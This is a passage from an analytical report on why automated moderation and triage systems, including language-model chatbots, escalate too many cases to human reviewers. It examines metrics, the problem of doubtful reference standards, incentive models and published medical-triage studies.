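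Since people disagree about p, the method plots net benefit over a range of p values and compares each system with the two default policies. The next table shows this comparison for the platform, with net benefit in harmful items per 100,000. Escalating nothing always has a net benefit of zero.

| p | A miss is this many times as bad as an unneeded review | Present threshold | Lower threshold | Escalate everything |
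|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 895 | 950 | 901 |
| 0.5% | 199 | 875 | 871 | 503 |
| 2% | 49 | 799 | 566 | −1,020 |
| 10% | 9 | 350 | −1,230 | −10,000 |
| 20% | 4 | −338 | −3,980 | −23,750 |

The net benefit of the present threshold falls below zero once p exceeds 15.4%, which is the system's precision at that threshold. In general, a system's escalations do more good than harm only if its precision is higher than p.

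The range of p has to suit the problem. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which compares ways to screen for opioid misuse, uses values from 5% to 50%. A chart with that range would leave out the platform's 2%, and the lower threshold would look worse than doing nothing at every point.

Net benefit is less favourable to Sentinel than Kim and colleagues' assessment that it has the best balance of the three remote-monitoring systems. The fixed cut-offs caught 10 more readings that needed action than Sentinel did, and raised 96 more unneeded alerts. They therefore have the higher net benefit if missing a reading that needs action is more than 9.6 times as bad as an unneeded alert, and a heart-failure clinic could easily set the ratio above that. But the calculation leaves out how urgent each alert was. The cut-offs labelled all 24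 emergencies merely urgent, so a clinician might have called those patients the next day, while Sentinel rated 23 of them emergencies.

Net benefits cannot be compared across test sets, because the highest possible value is the share of cases that need action, according to *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis*. A perfect system would score 0.01 on the platform and 0.22 on the remote-monitoring readings.

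### When the reference standard is doubtful

Every measure except the escalation rate and reviewer hours depends on knowing which cases needed human review. For Sentinel, the reference standard was the majority vote of three clinicians from a panel of three doctors and three nurse practitioners. Any two panel members gave the same reading the same level only 59.7% of the time. When members regraded some of the readings, they gave the same level as before 75.8% of the time on average. One member classified 0.8% of readings as emergencies, and another classified 16% as emergencies.

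Kim and colleagues excluded the 33 of 500 readings for which all three clinicians chose different levels, leaving 467. Their totals imply that Sentinel had escalated 22 of the 33. Its precision would have been 55% if the clinicians had judged all 22 escalations unnecessary, and 69% if they had judged them all necessary. Kim and colleagues also tried a more cautious standard, the highest level that any of the three clinicians gave. On that standard, with all 500 readings included, the false-escalation rate is 8% instead of 14.3%, although Sentinel escalated the same readings.

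Two physicians then re-graded the 17 readings that Sentinel had placed two or more levels above the majority. According to the paper, they validated its escalation in 88% and 94% of cases. Those percentages include "debatable" cases, in which the physician chose a level above the majority's but below Sentinel's. One physician fully supported Sentinel's level in 7 of the 17 cases and the other in 11. After discussing the cases, they agreed that 11 escalations were justified and 6 were debatable, and that the majority had been right in none.

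This is weaker support for Sentinel than it looks. The physicians could see the clinicians' original grades and Sentinel's full reasoning, which may have persuaded them. They also re-graded only cases where Sentinel had gone higher than the majority, so their verdicts could reduce its over-triage rate but never raise it. Removing all 11 justified cases still leaves 94 over-triaged readings, which lowers the rate from 22.5% to 20.1%. No physician re-graded the 88 readings that were one level too high.

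Still, the majority seems to have missed some sick patients. An 87-year-old woman with swollen legs, discharged from hospital the day before, had gained about 12 pounds in two days, a sign of fluid retention. Most of the clinicians who graded her reading saw no issue. Sentinel rated it urgent. One of the two physicians agreed, and the other called it an emergency. The original clinicians had her history on screen and unlimited time, but members of the panel typically spent 7 to 28 seconds on a reading.

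The difficulty remains when the standard uses outcomes or injury scores. Lossius and colleagues applied eight definitions of major trauma to their 1,384 patients. Over-triage was 57.5% when the definition included a high injury score, a penetrating wound to a vital area, death within 30 days or a long stay in intensive care, but 89.4% when it included only death or a penetrating wound to a vital area. In the Swedish trauma study, 102 of the 205 escalated patients counted as over-triaged because their injury scores were too low, but 21 of those 102 needed an emergency intervention.

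Because the standard is so uncertain, a small difference in over-triage between two systems means little unless the same people judged both on the same cases. It would help if the judges graded a random mix of agreements and disagreements without knowing what the software had decided.

### Test sets with too many emergencies

Researchers often include many serious cases in a test set because a realistic sample would contain too few to study. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 short patient descriptions, 25 of them about patients who needed immediate emergency care. They gave each description to six chatbots, three times per chatbot. They point out that a chatbot could send every patient to the emergency department, miss no emergencies, and still be correct in half the cases.

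Precision is the measure most distorted when the share of emergencies in a test set differs from the share in real use. In the test, ChatGPT, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, sent every true emergency to the emergency department, along with 4% of the other cases. That was 75 correct referrals and 3 unneeded ones, a precision of 96%. Among 100,000 people of whom 1,000 had an emergency, the same rates would produce 1,000 correct referrals and 3,960 unneeded ones, a precision of 20%.

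Three of the other chatbots sent no non-emergency case to the emergency department. But the test included only 25 such cases, and a system that wrongly escalates one non-emergency in ten would still have about a 7% chance of escalating none of them. At a 1% base rate, that system's precision would be about 9%. A test needs many more non-emergency cases to establish a low false-escalation rate.

The measured rate also depends on which recommendations the researchers count as over-escalation. Cai and colleagues used three levels of care: emergency department, outpatient appointment and watching the symptoms at home. When staying at home was right, the chatbots recommended it in only 51.5% to 87.9% of answers. Home is the lowest level, so all the errors there were over-triage. Hardly any of them show up in the emergency-department figures, because most of the wrong answers recommended an outpatient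 appointment.

If researchers know the real base rate, they can correct for a sample with too many serious cases. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* covers studies that include every patient who fell ill but only a sample of those who did not. To calculate net benefit and other measures in these studies, researchers have to weight each healthy patient to represent the similar people left out.

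Reweighting works only if the cases in the test resemble the ones in practice. Cai and colleagues deliberately included borderline complaints and misleading details, such as patients playing down their symptoms, so their cases may be harder to judge than most. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent diagnoses patients, and the software accepts the half of the diagnoses with the strongest evidence and sends the rest to clinicians. For liver cancer, 98.9% of the accepted diagnoses were right in a set of 181 patients, 14% of whom had the rarer and more difficult type. In a larger set where 37% had that type, 88.3% of the accepted diagnoses were right.

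### The cases nobody checks

Once a system is in use, reviewers see only the items it escalates. They can count the unnecessary escalations but not the harmful items the system published without review. Statisticians call the resulting distortion verification bias.

On the imaginary platform, the moderators know they found 900 harmful items among the 5,850 in the queue. If they missed another 100, the detection rate is 90%, and if they missed another 900, it is 50%, but the queue, its precision and the reviewer hours are the same in both cases. The false-escalation rate also barely changes, because a few hundred missed items make little difference among more than 94,000. A team that raises its threshold can therefore see over-escalation fall without seeing that it misses more harmful items. User complaints reveal some of these misses, but mostly those that someone noticed and bothered to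 report.

The remedy is to have people check a random sample of the cases the software handled alone. Qiu and colleagues likewise want hospitals to keep monitoring errors among the diagnoses that their software accepts. When harms are rare, the sample has to be large. Only about one in 940 of the platform's unescalated items is harmful, so an audit of 1,000 would find no harmful items about a third of the time. That result would be compatible with as many as 280 misses, or a detection rate as low as 76%. An audit of 10,000 items would find about 11, which narrows the detection rate to between 83% and 95%. At three minutes an item, the larger audit would take 500 hours, more than the moderators spend on the whole queue.

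An audit takes less time if it samples more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 80 of the 100 missed items are among the 10,000 that scored just below the threshold. Checking a random 2,000 of these takes 100 hours and should find about 16 misses, each representing five in the full group. The auditors would still need a smaller sample of the low-scoring items, because software can be wrong even when its confidence is high. When Qiu and colleagues withheld the scans of liver-cancer patients, some wrong diagnoses ranked in the half that the software accepted, and they were wrong again in five repeat runs.

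### Items, minutes and computing costs

Counting escalated items is easier than timing reviewers. In *Resolve, Clear, or Defer*, Potlapally, Brunda Yogananda and colleagues (2026) describe a system that sorts detections of possible animals in wildlife photographs and passes the doubtful ones to an expert. They define review burden as (H + D) / N, where H is the number of detections an expert has reviewed, D is the number awaiting review, and N is the total. They say this counts items, not time or mental effort. It also leaves out the 100 detections an expert must label to set up the system. The expert may label up to 800 more afterwards.

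The number of items is a reasonable measure of work only if unneeded reviews take about as long as needed ones. If a moderator on the imaginary platform took one minute to dismiss a harmless item and ten to handle a harmful one, the present queue would take 232.5 hours. Harmless items would make up 85% of the queue but only 35% of the working time, so the item count would overstate the waste. Lowering the threshold would multiply the number of items by 3.6 but the hours by only 2.1. If harmless items were harder to judge and took longer than harmful ones, the item count would understate the waste.

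The total also depends on the mean review time, which a few long cases can raise far above the median. In the Sentinel study, one nurse practitioner had a median of 25.5 seconds per reading but took more than 50 seconds on a quarter of them. Kim and colleagues note that these times exclude finding the patient's records, which a clinician would have to do in practice.

Some papers leave reviewers' time out of their cost measures. Qiu and colleagues use the computing needed for one consultation by the AI agent as their unit of cost. Accepting or deferring cases after a single run uses 1.27 units per case, comparing five runs uses 5.27, and sending every case to a clinician uses 0. On their hardest test set, the software never qualified to accept a diagnosis alone, so every case went to a clinician. The average cost they report for this policy is 0.00, the lowest in their results, even though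 it makes the most work for clinicians. They acknowledge that they did not measure clinicians' review time.

Their headline figures have a similar gap because they don't count unnecessary reviews. On common acute illnesses, 98.9% of the diagnoses that the software accepted were right, and it sent nearly 97% of all wrong diagnoses to clinicians. But it also sent them about 190 correct diagnoses, so roughly seven in ten reviews would have changed nothing. This is largely because the software was set to accept only half the cases, although the agent was right in about 84% of all cases.

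Kim and colleagues estimate that Sentinel could process 1,000 readings a day for about $124,000 a year. That pays for the AI model, but not for infrastructure or clinicians to act on the alerts. At the rate in their test, Sentinel would send about 332 alerts a day, 126 of which would call for contacting a patient within the hour.

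## Why do systems escalate too much?

When harm is rare, even a well-chosen escalation threshold sends reviewers many harmless items. Several factors push systems to escalate more than such a threshold would, and researchers have tested some of these factors much better than others.

### Who gets blamed

A missed escalation usually leaves a victim, a date, and a log showing that the software received the case and didn't escalate it, so an inquiry can trace the miss to whoever set the threshold. The imaginary platform's 4,950 unneeded reviews leave no such record. Each takes a moderator a few minutes, and the cost usually falls on a different team's budget. An engineer who lowers the threshold after a disaster has protected herself from blame if it happens again, and she is unlikely to be asked about the moderators' hours.

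OpenAI's police referrals jumped after the Tumbler Ridge killings. This is consistent with this explanation, but it could also mean that the company had been reporting too little before.

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) was the first paper to model the problem formally, using banks' reports of suspected money laundering. Banks must tell the government about transfers that look suspicious. They are fined for failing to report a transfer that is later prosecuted as laundering, but not for reporting an honest customer, so they have an incentive to report too much.

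An earlier draft, Takáts (2006), sets out the steps. The bank can pay to monitor a transfer, which gives it a signal, high or low, about whether the transfer is laundering. It then reports the transfer or stays silent. The government can't see the signal, because a short report can't convey everything the bank knows. It sees only whether a report arrived, and decides how hard to investigate. The bank will report even a transfer with a low signal when

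chance it is laundering × chance investigators uncover it × fine > cost of a report

This is the cost-ratio rule for escalation, with the fine in place of the harm.

Suppose a bank handles 100,000 transfers, 1,000 of them laundering, and its signal is right 90% of the time. The signal is then high for 900 laundering transfers and 9,900 honest ones. Monitoring costs $1 per transfer and each report costs $100. In the model, investigators put more effort into transfers that are more likely to be laundering. Suppose that if they could see from the reports which transfers had a high signal, they would uncover 74% of the laundering among those transfers and 1% among the rest.

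| Fine for silence | What the bank does | Reports | Share of reports that are laundering | Laundering prosecuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Does not monitor or report | 0 | – | 89 |
| $1 million | Reports the high signals | 10,800 | 8.3% | 670 |
| $10 million | Reports everything | 100,000 | 1% | 89 |

With these numbers, the bank reports everything once the fine passes about $8.9 million. Investigators then learn nothing from the reports and prosecute the same 89 cases. Society is worse off than with no fine, because someone has to pay for the monitoring and the 100,000 reports.

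Takáts concludes that the fine for failing to report laundering should fall as laundering becomes more harmful. Investigators will then look harder at unreported transfers too, which raises the bank's risk from not reporting even if the law stays the same. Takáts also concludes that the government may need to charge banks for each report. If a fee raised the cost of a report from $100 to $200, the bank would not start reporting everything until the fine exceeded about $17.8 million. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole, because each extra report would still cost the bank that filed it.

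The American record roughly matches the model's predictions. Penalties for laundering offences rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. In 2002 FinCEN, the US agency that receives the reports, started fining institutions for neglecting them, and its fines reached $35 million in 2004. Reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained of "defensive filing", in which banks reported transactions whether or not they were suspicious.

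I would not put much weight on the prosecutions, though.

Money-laundering prosecutions began to fall three years before FinCEN's first fine, and much else changed after September 2001. Prosecutors who had shifted their attention to terrorism might have brought fewer laundering cases regardless of what banks sent them.

*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared Italian banks' reports before and after on-site inspections by the authorities. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities then intervened, but the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts's model, in which more pressure can also produce better information within some range. A rise in reports after a crackdown is therefore not enough to show that banks are over-reporting. Nor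 would a rise in reports from American online platforms be enough to show this after the REPORT Act, which raised the fines for failing to report child sexual exploitation.

### Eight models, eight thresholds

Language models also differ in how readily they escalate a case, even when nobody has told them how serious an error would be. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on records of real human decisions. The models had to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel a booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd-workers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher.

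Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and made a prediction, usually with a hint about how predictable such cases were, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. In the second, the model was shown its prediction and chose either to act on it or to escalate to a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the accuracy stated in the hint to find how likely a prediction had to be correct before each model would act on it. They fitted a straight line to the results and read off the accuracy at which the model escalated half the time.

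The last column of the table converts each figure into the cost ratio for which it would be the right threshold.

| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | An error would have to cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no finite number |
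| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | no finite number |

A figure over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half its cases even if its predictions were certain to be right. Such figures are extrapolations, and some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. But the spread is too wide to be an artefact of the line. When accuracy is 90% and an error costs as much as four reviews, acting has an expected cost of 0.4 reviews and escalating costs 1, yet four of the eight models would escalate more often than not.

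A model's size doesn't predict its escalation threshold. The larger Qwen model escalates much more readily than the smaller one, but the larger GPT-5 model escalates much less readily than the smaller one. A company that switches models within the same family could therefore multiply its reviewers' work, or remove most of it, without changing its instructions.

The models also judged their own accuracy poorly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint, recorded how often each model escalated, and looked up which stated accuracy had produced the same rate before. They used that accuracy as the model's estimate of its own accuracy. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while actual accuracy ranged from 75% to 80%.

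Overconfident models should escalate less, but they don't always. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate of its own accuracy and still escalated heavily. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its accuracy was 80%, close to the true 78%, but only because its errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on some loan applications and overestimated it by as much as 27 on some Wikipedia comments. A bank using it would therefore complain of too many escalations, and a moderation team of too few. These estimates are inferred from the models' behaviour rather than reported by the models, so any noise in the escalation rates affects them too.

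In a side test on moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, the six models escalated between 68% and 100% of cases, and the hint made little difference. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju consider this appropriate because such questions have no objectively correct answer.

### Telling a model what an error costs

The obvious remedy is to tell the model the costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two of the models that a wrong action costs four times as much as an escalation, which makes 75% accuracy the right threshold for acting without escalating. They also let the models reason longer before answering. They scored each model on how often it made the lower-cost choice.

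| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless it could also reason about them. GPT-5-mini improved by 11 points when given the costs alone, perhaps because its lowest reasoning setting still includes some reasoning.

These results are weaker evidence about over-escalation than they seem. Both models had thresholds well below 75%, so their usual mistake at this cost ratio was to act when they should have escalated. Nobody tested the same instructions on Llama 3.3 70B or Mixtral 8x7B, the two models that escalated most.

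Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples, worked much better. The examples showed Qwen3.5-9B how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result exceeded 1. The ratios ran from 2 to 50, so the model had to learn both when to escalate and when not to. It then made the right choice every time in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and wording, and 98.3% of the time in the other. These results include the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

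The model learned a calculation that needs an accuracy figure as input. Without the hint, it made up a figure, typically between 75% and 85%, and used that instead. Its score on the hotel and loan cases fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% when an error cost four times as much as a review. Outside an experiment, an accurate hint is often unavailable.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that they tested few models, that every task had only two possible answers, and that they assumed fixed, known costs. The experiment also used recorded decisions in place of human reviewers, so it can't show whether a person would have welcomed the escalated cases.

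### Pain, bleeding and head injuries

The content of a case causes some over-escalation. In *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025) gave language models 1,057 conversations between triage nurses and patients at three Korean hospitals. The nurses had rated 761 of the patients urgent and 296 not urgent. The study left out the most critical patients, whom staff treat at once.

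Lee and colleagues then read the cases that the three best models had all got wrong in the same way. In 26 of them, the models had rated the patient too urgent. One of these was the nurse's mistake, and 13 were minor injuries in which somebody had mentioned pain or bleeding. The models tended to rate even slight head injuries as urgent, as well as nosebleeds and blood in the urine from a bladder infection.

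Lee and colleagues suggest that the models give too much weight to particular words. That is plausible, but reading the errors can't prove it, because many urgent patients also mention pain and bleeding. A better test would change the word and leave the rest of the conversation the same. Some of the apparent errors may also not be errors. When senior physicians re-rated 50 of the patients, they disagreed with the nurses about four and rated all four more urgent than the nurses had.

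Cues of this kind also can't explain why models differ so much on the same conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated about 33 of the 296 non-urgent patients as urgent, GPT-4.1 about 169, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 227.

A second set of instructions gave one example of each urgency level and told the models to choose the rating less likely to miss an urgent patient if they were still unsure. Gemini 2.5 Flash's unneeded urgent ratings rose from 33 to about 198. It also found about 162 more of the urgent patients, roughly one for each extra false alarm, which many emergency departments would accept. But GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unneeded urgent ratings than before, about 124 and 171. Because the examples and the advice were added together, their separate effects are unclear, so it's worth measuring the effect of adding "if in doubt, escalate" to a prompt.

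### When any check can escalate

Many systems run several checks on each case, perhaps one for threats, one for fraud and one for self-harm, and escalate if any of them fires. If each of n independent checks wrongly flags a share f of harmless cases, the share that at least one of them flags is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If ten independent checks each wrongly flag 1% of harmless items, the chance that at least one flags a given harmless item is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The table applies this formula to the 99,000 harmless items on the imaginary platform.

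| Checks, each wrong on 1% of harmless items | Harmless items escalated | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 1% |
| 5 | 4,852 | 4.9% |
| 10 | 9,466 | 9.6% |
| 20 | 18,027 | 18.2% |
| 50 | 39,104 | 39.5% |

Suppose the platform still catches about 900 harmful items. Nearly half of the queue would be harmful with a single check, but less than a tenth would be with ten. To keep the overall false-escalation rate at 1%, each of the ten checks could wrongly flag only about 0.1% of harmless items. The problem is easy to overlook if a different team owns each check, because every team can truthfully report a false-escalation rate of 1%.

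Real checks are seldom independent. If all ten made the same mistakes, the overall rate would stay at 1%, and if their mistakes never overlapped, it would be 10%, so independence is close to the worst case. But the overall rate can't be lower than the highest individual rate. If a hospital treated patients as urgent whenever any of the three models in the Korean study did, it would over-triage at least the 227 patients that Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged.

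The formula also covers a single check that runs many times. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out that whenever an AI agent calls a tool or commits a change, it has implicitly decided not to ask. If an agent stops needlessly at 1% of its steps, and the stops are independent, it would interrupt its user at least once in about 40% of 50-step tasks.

### Rules that require a human

Legal requirements can also lead systems to escalate cases to people. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The requirement does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical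 devices.

Older systems may avoid the requirements for longer. Before the amendment passed, Soares (2026) reported in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that systems already on the market by the new dates would not have to comply unless they were significantly modified. Systems intended for public authorities would have until the end of 2030.

A rule like this could cause over-escalation if a cautious compliance department decided that the safest way to prove oversight was to have a person sign off on every case. It is hard to say how often that happens. The best-known criticism of such rules, Green's (2022) *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, addresses other problems. Green surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't provide the oversight the policies expect. Second, because the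 policies assume that people can, they make it seem acceptable for governments to use faulty algorithms without fixing them. The agency gets a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the front-line employee who approved the result can be blamed.

If Green is right, escalation can shift responsibility as well as work. An organisation that fears blame for a missed case has a reason to send cases to a person, even if that person is unlikely to improve on the software. The volume of cases makes improvement even less likely. Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, quotes Green as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

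There is still a good case for oversight rules. Software applies its rules to people its designers didn't anticipate, and someone has to be able to notice and make an exception. Human review also lets a person who is refused a loan argue their case with an official, which they can't do with a score. Without a legal duty, a company that saves money by removing people from the process has little reason to keep them, particularly if its mistakes mainly harm outsiders. Green's findings are a reason to demand evidence that oversight works. He proposes requiring agencies to produce that evidence and submit it to public review before they adopt an algorithm.

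Article 14 also requires much less than human approval of every case. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for malfunctions, override its output and stop it, and must be aware of the temptation to trust it too much. The article requires people to check each result only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive the second check for police, border and asylum work. A lender could let its software decide most loan applications alone and still comply with Article 14, provided trained staff monitored the decisions and could reverse them.

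## How often do medical triage systems over-escalate?

Published over-triage rates for medical software range from about 5% to 65%. Much of that spread comes from differences in which cases researchers chose, what they counted as an error and which denominator they used. Most of the recent figures come from written cases, since few researchers have observed these systems advising people who were deciding whether to seek care.

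### Symptom checkers and real patients

In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) looked for studies of automated triage that used real patient encounters. Their search covered January 2015 to November 2025 and found only four. All four tested symptom checkers that follow fixed rules or decision trees, so none evaluated a chatbot or any other machine-learning system.

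In the review, over-triage ranged from 8% to 29% and under-triage from 2% to 17.2%. Three of the four studies reported an over-triage rate, and each measured it differently.

| Tool | Over-triage | Who counts as over-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Omaolo, Finland | 29% (255 of 877) | Walk-in patients given a more urgent level than a triage nurse gave them |
| Prototype symptom checker, Canada | 27% (76 of 281) | Emergency department patients sent to hospital when a physician would have chosen less urgent care |
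| "Should I see a doctor?" app, Netherlands | 8% (10 of 126) | Users told to call a doctor when a telephone nurse said they need not |

Omaolo sorts patients into several levels, so its rating can differ from a nurse's in many ways. It matched the nurse's level exactly for only 54% of patients. It under-triaged 151 patients (17.2%), but only 21 of them were people the nurse considered urgent and Omaolo directed to non-urgent care or self-care. The Finnish researchers reviewed those 21 cases and found none in which the patient's safety had suffered. Ada, a commercial symptom checker they ran for comparison, over-triaged 57.1% of patients.

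The Dutch app gives only two answers, call or don't call, so telling someone to call today when they need an appointment next week doesn't count as an error. The 8% is also low because it is a share of all 126 users, including those who needed to call. The app's published accuracy figures imply that the nurses thought 38 of the 126 didn't need to call and that the app told 10 of those 38 to call anyway, a false-escalation rate of 26%. Only 126 of the study's 4,456 respondents had a nurse's opinion to compare with.

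In the Canadian study, the 27% figure covers people who had already gone to an emergency department. The 2% under-triage rate covers a larger group, including 300 primary-care patients, and counts only missed urgent cases that could have led to harm. Comparing the two rates may therefore exaggerate how much the tool leans toward over-triage.

The fourth study, of an American COVID-19 tool, judged the tool's advice by whether patients went to an emergency department within 48 hours. This method counts good advice to go as a false alarm if the patient ignores it, and unnecessary advice to go as a success if the patient follows it.

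Alamoudi and colleagues recalculated the results of the first three studies by classifying each case as needing either professional care or self-care. Over-triage then averaged 9.6% (95% confidence interval 4.7% to 18.6%), and under-triage averaged 5.9% (0.8% to 32.6%). The intervals overlap, and the one for under-triage is very wide, so we can't tell from these three studies which error is more common.

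### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues had tested it with 960 prompts, as reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. They ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether someone had offered a misleading opinion about the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting to care.

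Three physicians set the correct level of urgency for each vignette. They accepted either of two neighbouring levels for half the vignettes. The table covers the other half, for which they accepted only one level.

| Correct advice | Responses | Right | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% | – |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
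| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| Go to the emergency department | 64 | 48.4% | – | 51.6% |

The chatbot triaged 35% of non-urgent cases and 48% of emergencies correctly, so its error rates were 65% and 52%. The paper's abstract gives the 35% and 48% figures after mentioning "the most dangerous failures", so they could be mistaken for error rates.

Most of the 83 over-triaged responses to home-care cases recommended an appointment within weeks, which is one level too high, and none recommended an emergency department. The chatbot over-triaged home-care cases in 61 of 64 responses when it had only symptoms and history, and in 22 of 64 when it also had objective findings such as test results. It told a young man with a sore throat to stay at home all 16 times when it had his negative strep test and normal blood count, but over-triaged him 13 times without them.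 Most people who ask a chatbot about a sore throat have no test results, so the higher rate is probably closer to the rate in ordinary use.

The 64 emergency responses covered only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The chatbot missed no emergencies in a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta.

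### Why a different threshold would not fix it

A system that over-triages healthy people and under-triages sick ones can't reduce both errors by becoming more or less cautious. Using two thresholds, so that it's harder to leave the "stay at home" level and easier to reach the emergency level, wouldn't solve this for ChatGPT Health, because it made both errors at the emergency threshold. It recommended the emergency department in 35 of the 160 responses in the 24–48 hour group, but failed to do so for 33 of the 64 real emergencies.

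The paper's supplement breaks the results down by medical field and shows which patients the model ranked in the wrong order. The model sent the patient with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that the physicians thought could wait a day or two, to the emergency department in 22 of 32 responses, but sent the patient with the asthma attack in only 4 of 32. A lower threshold might have caught the asthma attack, but it would also have sent in more people with conditions like Bell's palsy. Correcting the ranking requires a better model or better information about the patient.

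Some of these errors are more understandable than others. One-sided facial weakness, for example, is also a sign of stroke. Among the least urgent cases, the chatbot over-triaged a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding in 31 of 32 responses and a patient with blood in the urine after exercise in 19 of 32. This fits Lee and colleagues' suspicion that models over-escalate whenever bleeding is mentioned, although many people would want a doctor to look at either symptom.

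With only 15 scenarios behind the table, one or two illnesses can move any row a long way. The 65% comes from four complaints.

### Crisis messages

Ramaswamy and colleagues also checked when the chatbot displayed a banner linking to the 988 suicide and crisis line. They used seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each again in two versions and under 16 conditions. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. For a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, it appeared all 16 times when the prompt gave only his symptoms and history, and never when the prompt added normal laboratory results. It never appeared for a patient who had lost his job and reported thoughts of killing himself.

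Girish Nadkarni, the paper's senior author, went further in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), calling the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts don't support that well. The banner appeared in 16 of the 96 responses to patients who had a method in mind (17%) and in 25 of the other 128 (20%). With only seven scenarios, a difference that small could easily come from which scenarios were chosen. The evidence that the alerts are inconsistent is much clearer, and that is a serious problem in itself because normal blood tests don't show whether a person is about to take an overdose.

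### OpenAI's reply and the dispute over format

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company also told Medical Economics that it built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it so far.

The test did rule out such conversations, because its prompt required the chatbot to answer with one of four letters even if it would normally ask for more information. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their design favored the chatbot, because real users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice.

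In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the format. They gave the vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sometimes in the original wording and sometimes as a patient might write them. They asked for either a letter or an ordinary answer, and two language models then assigned each ordinary answer to one of the four levels. The table shows how often the six models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes.

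| Wording | Answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with explanation | 16.7% |
| Original | Ordinary prose | 35.4% |
| Patient's own style | Ordinary prose | 50.0% |
| Patient's own style | One letter only | 20.8% |

When the models answered patient-style messages in prose, every miss was scored as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but the answers were usually more urgent than that. A typical answer to the diabetic patient without test results advised him to check his glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. A nurse on the telephone might give much the same advice, then wait for the readings.

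This weakens the 52% figure but does not refute it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, and they used only one of the 16 versions of each patient. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of those four vignettes in the original data. They also backed away from their earlier draft's claim that natural conversation restores triage performance. On the full set of 60 vignettes, patient-style messages answered in prose scored 78.7%, slightly below the original prompt's 81.8%.

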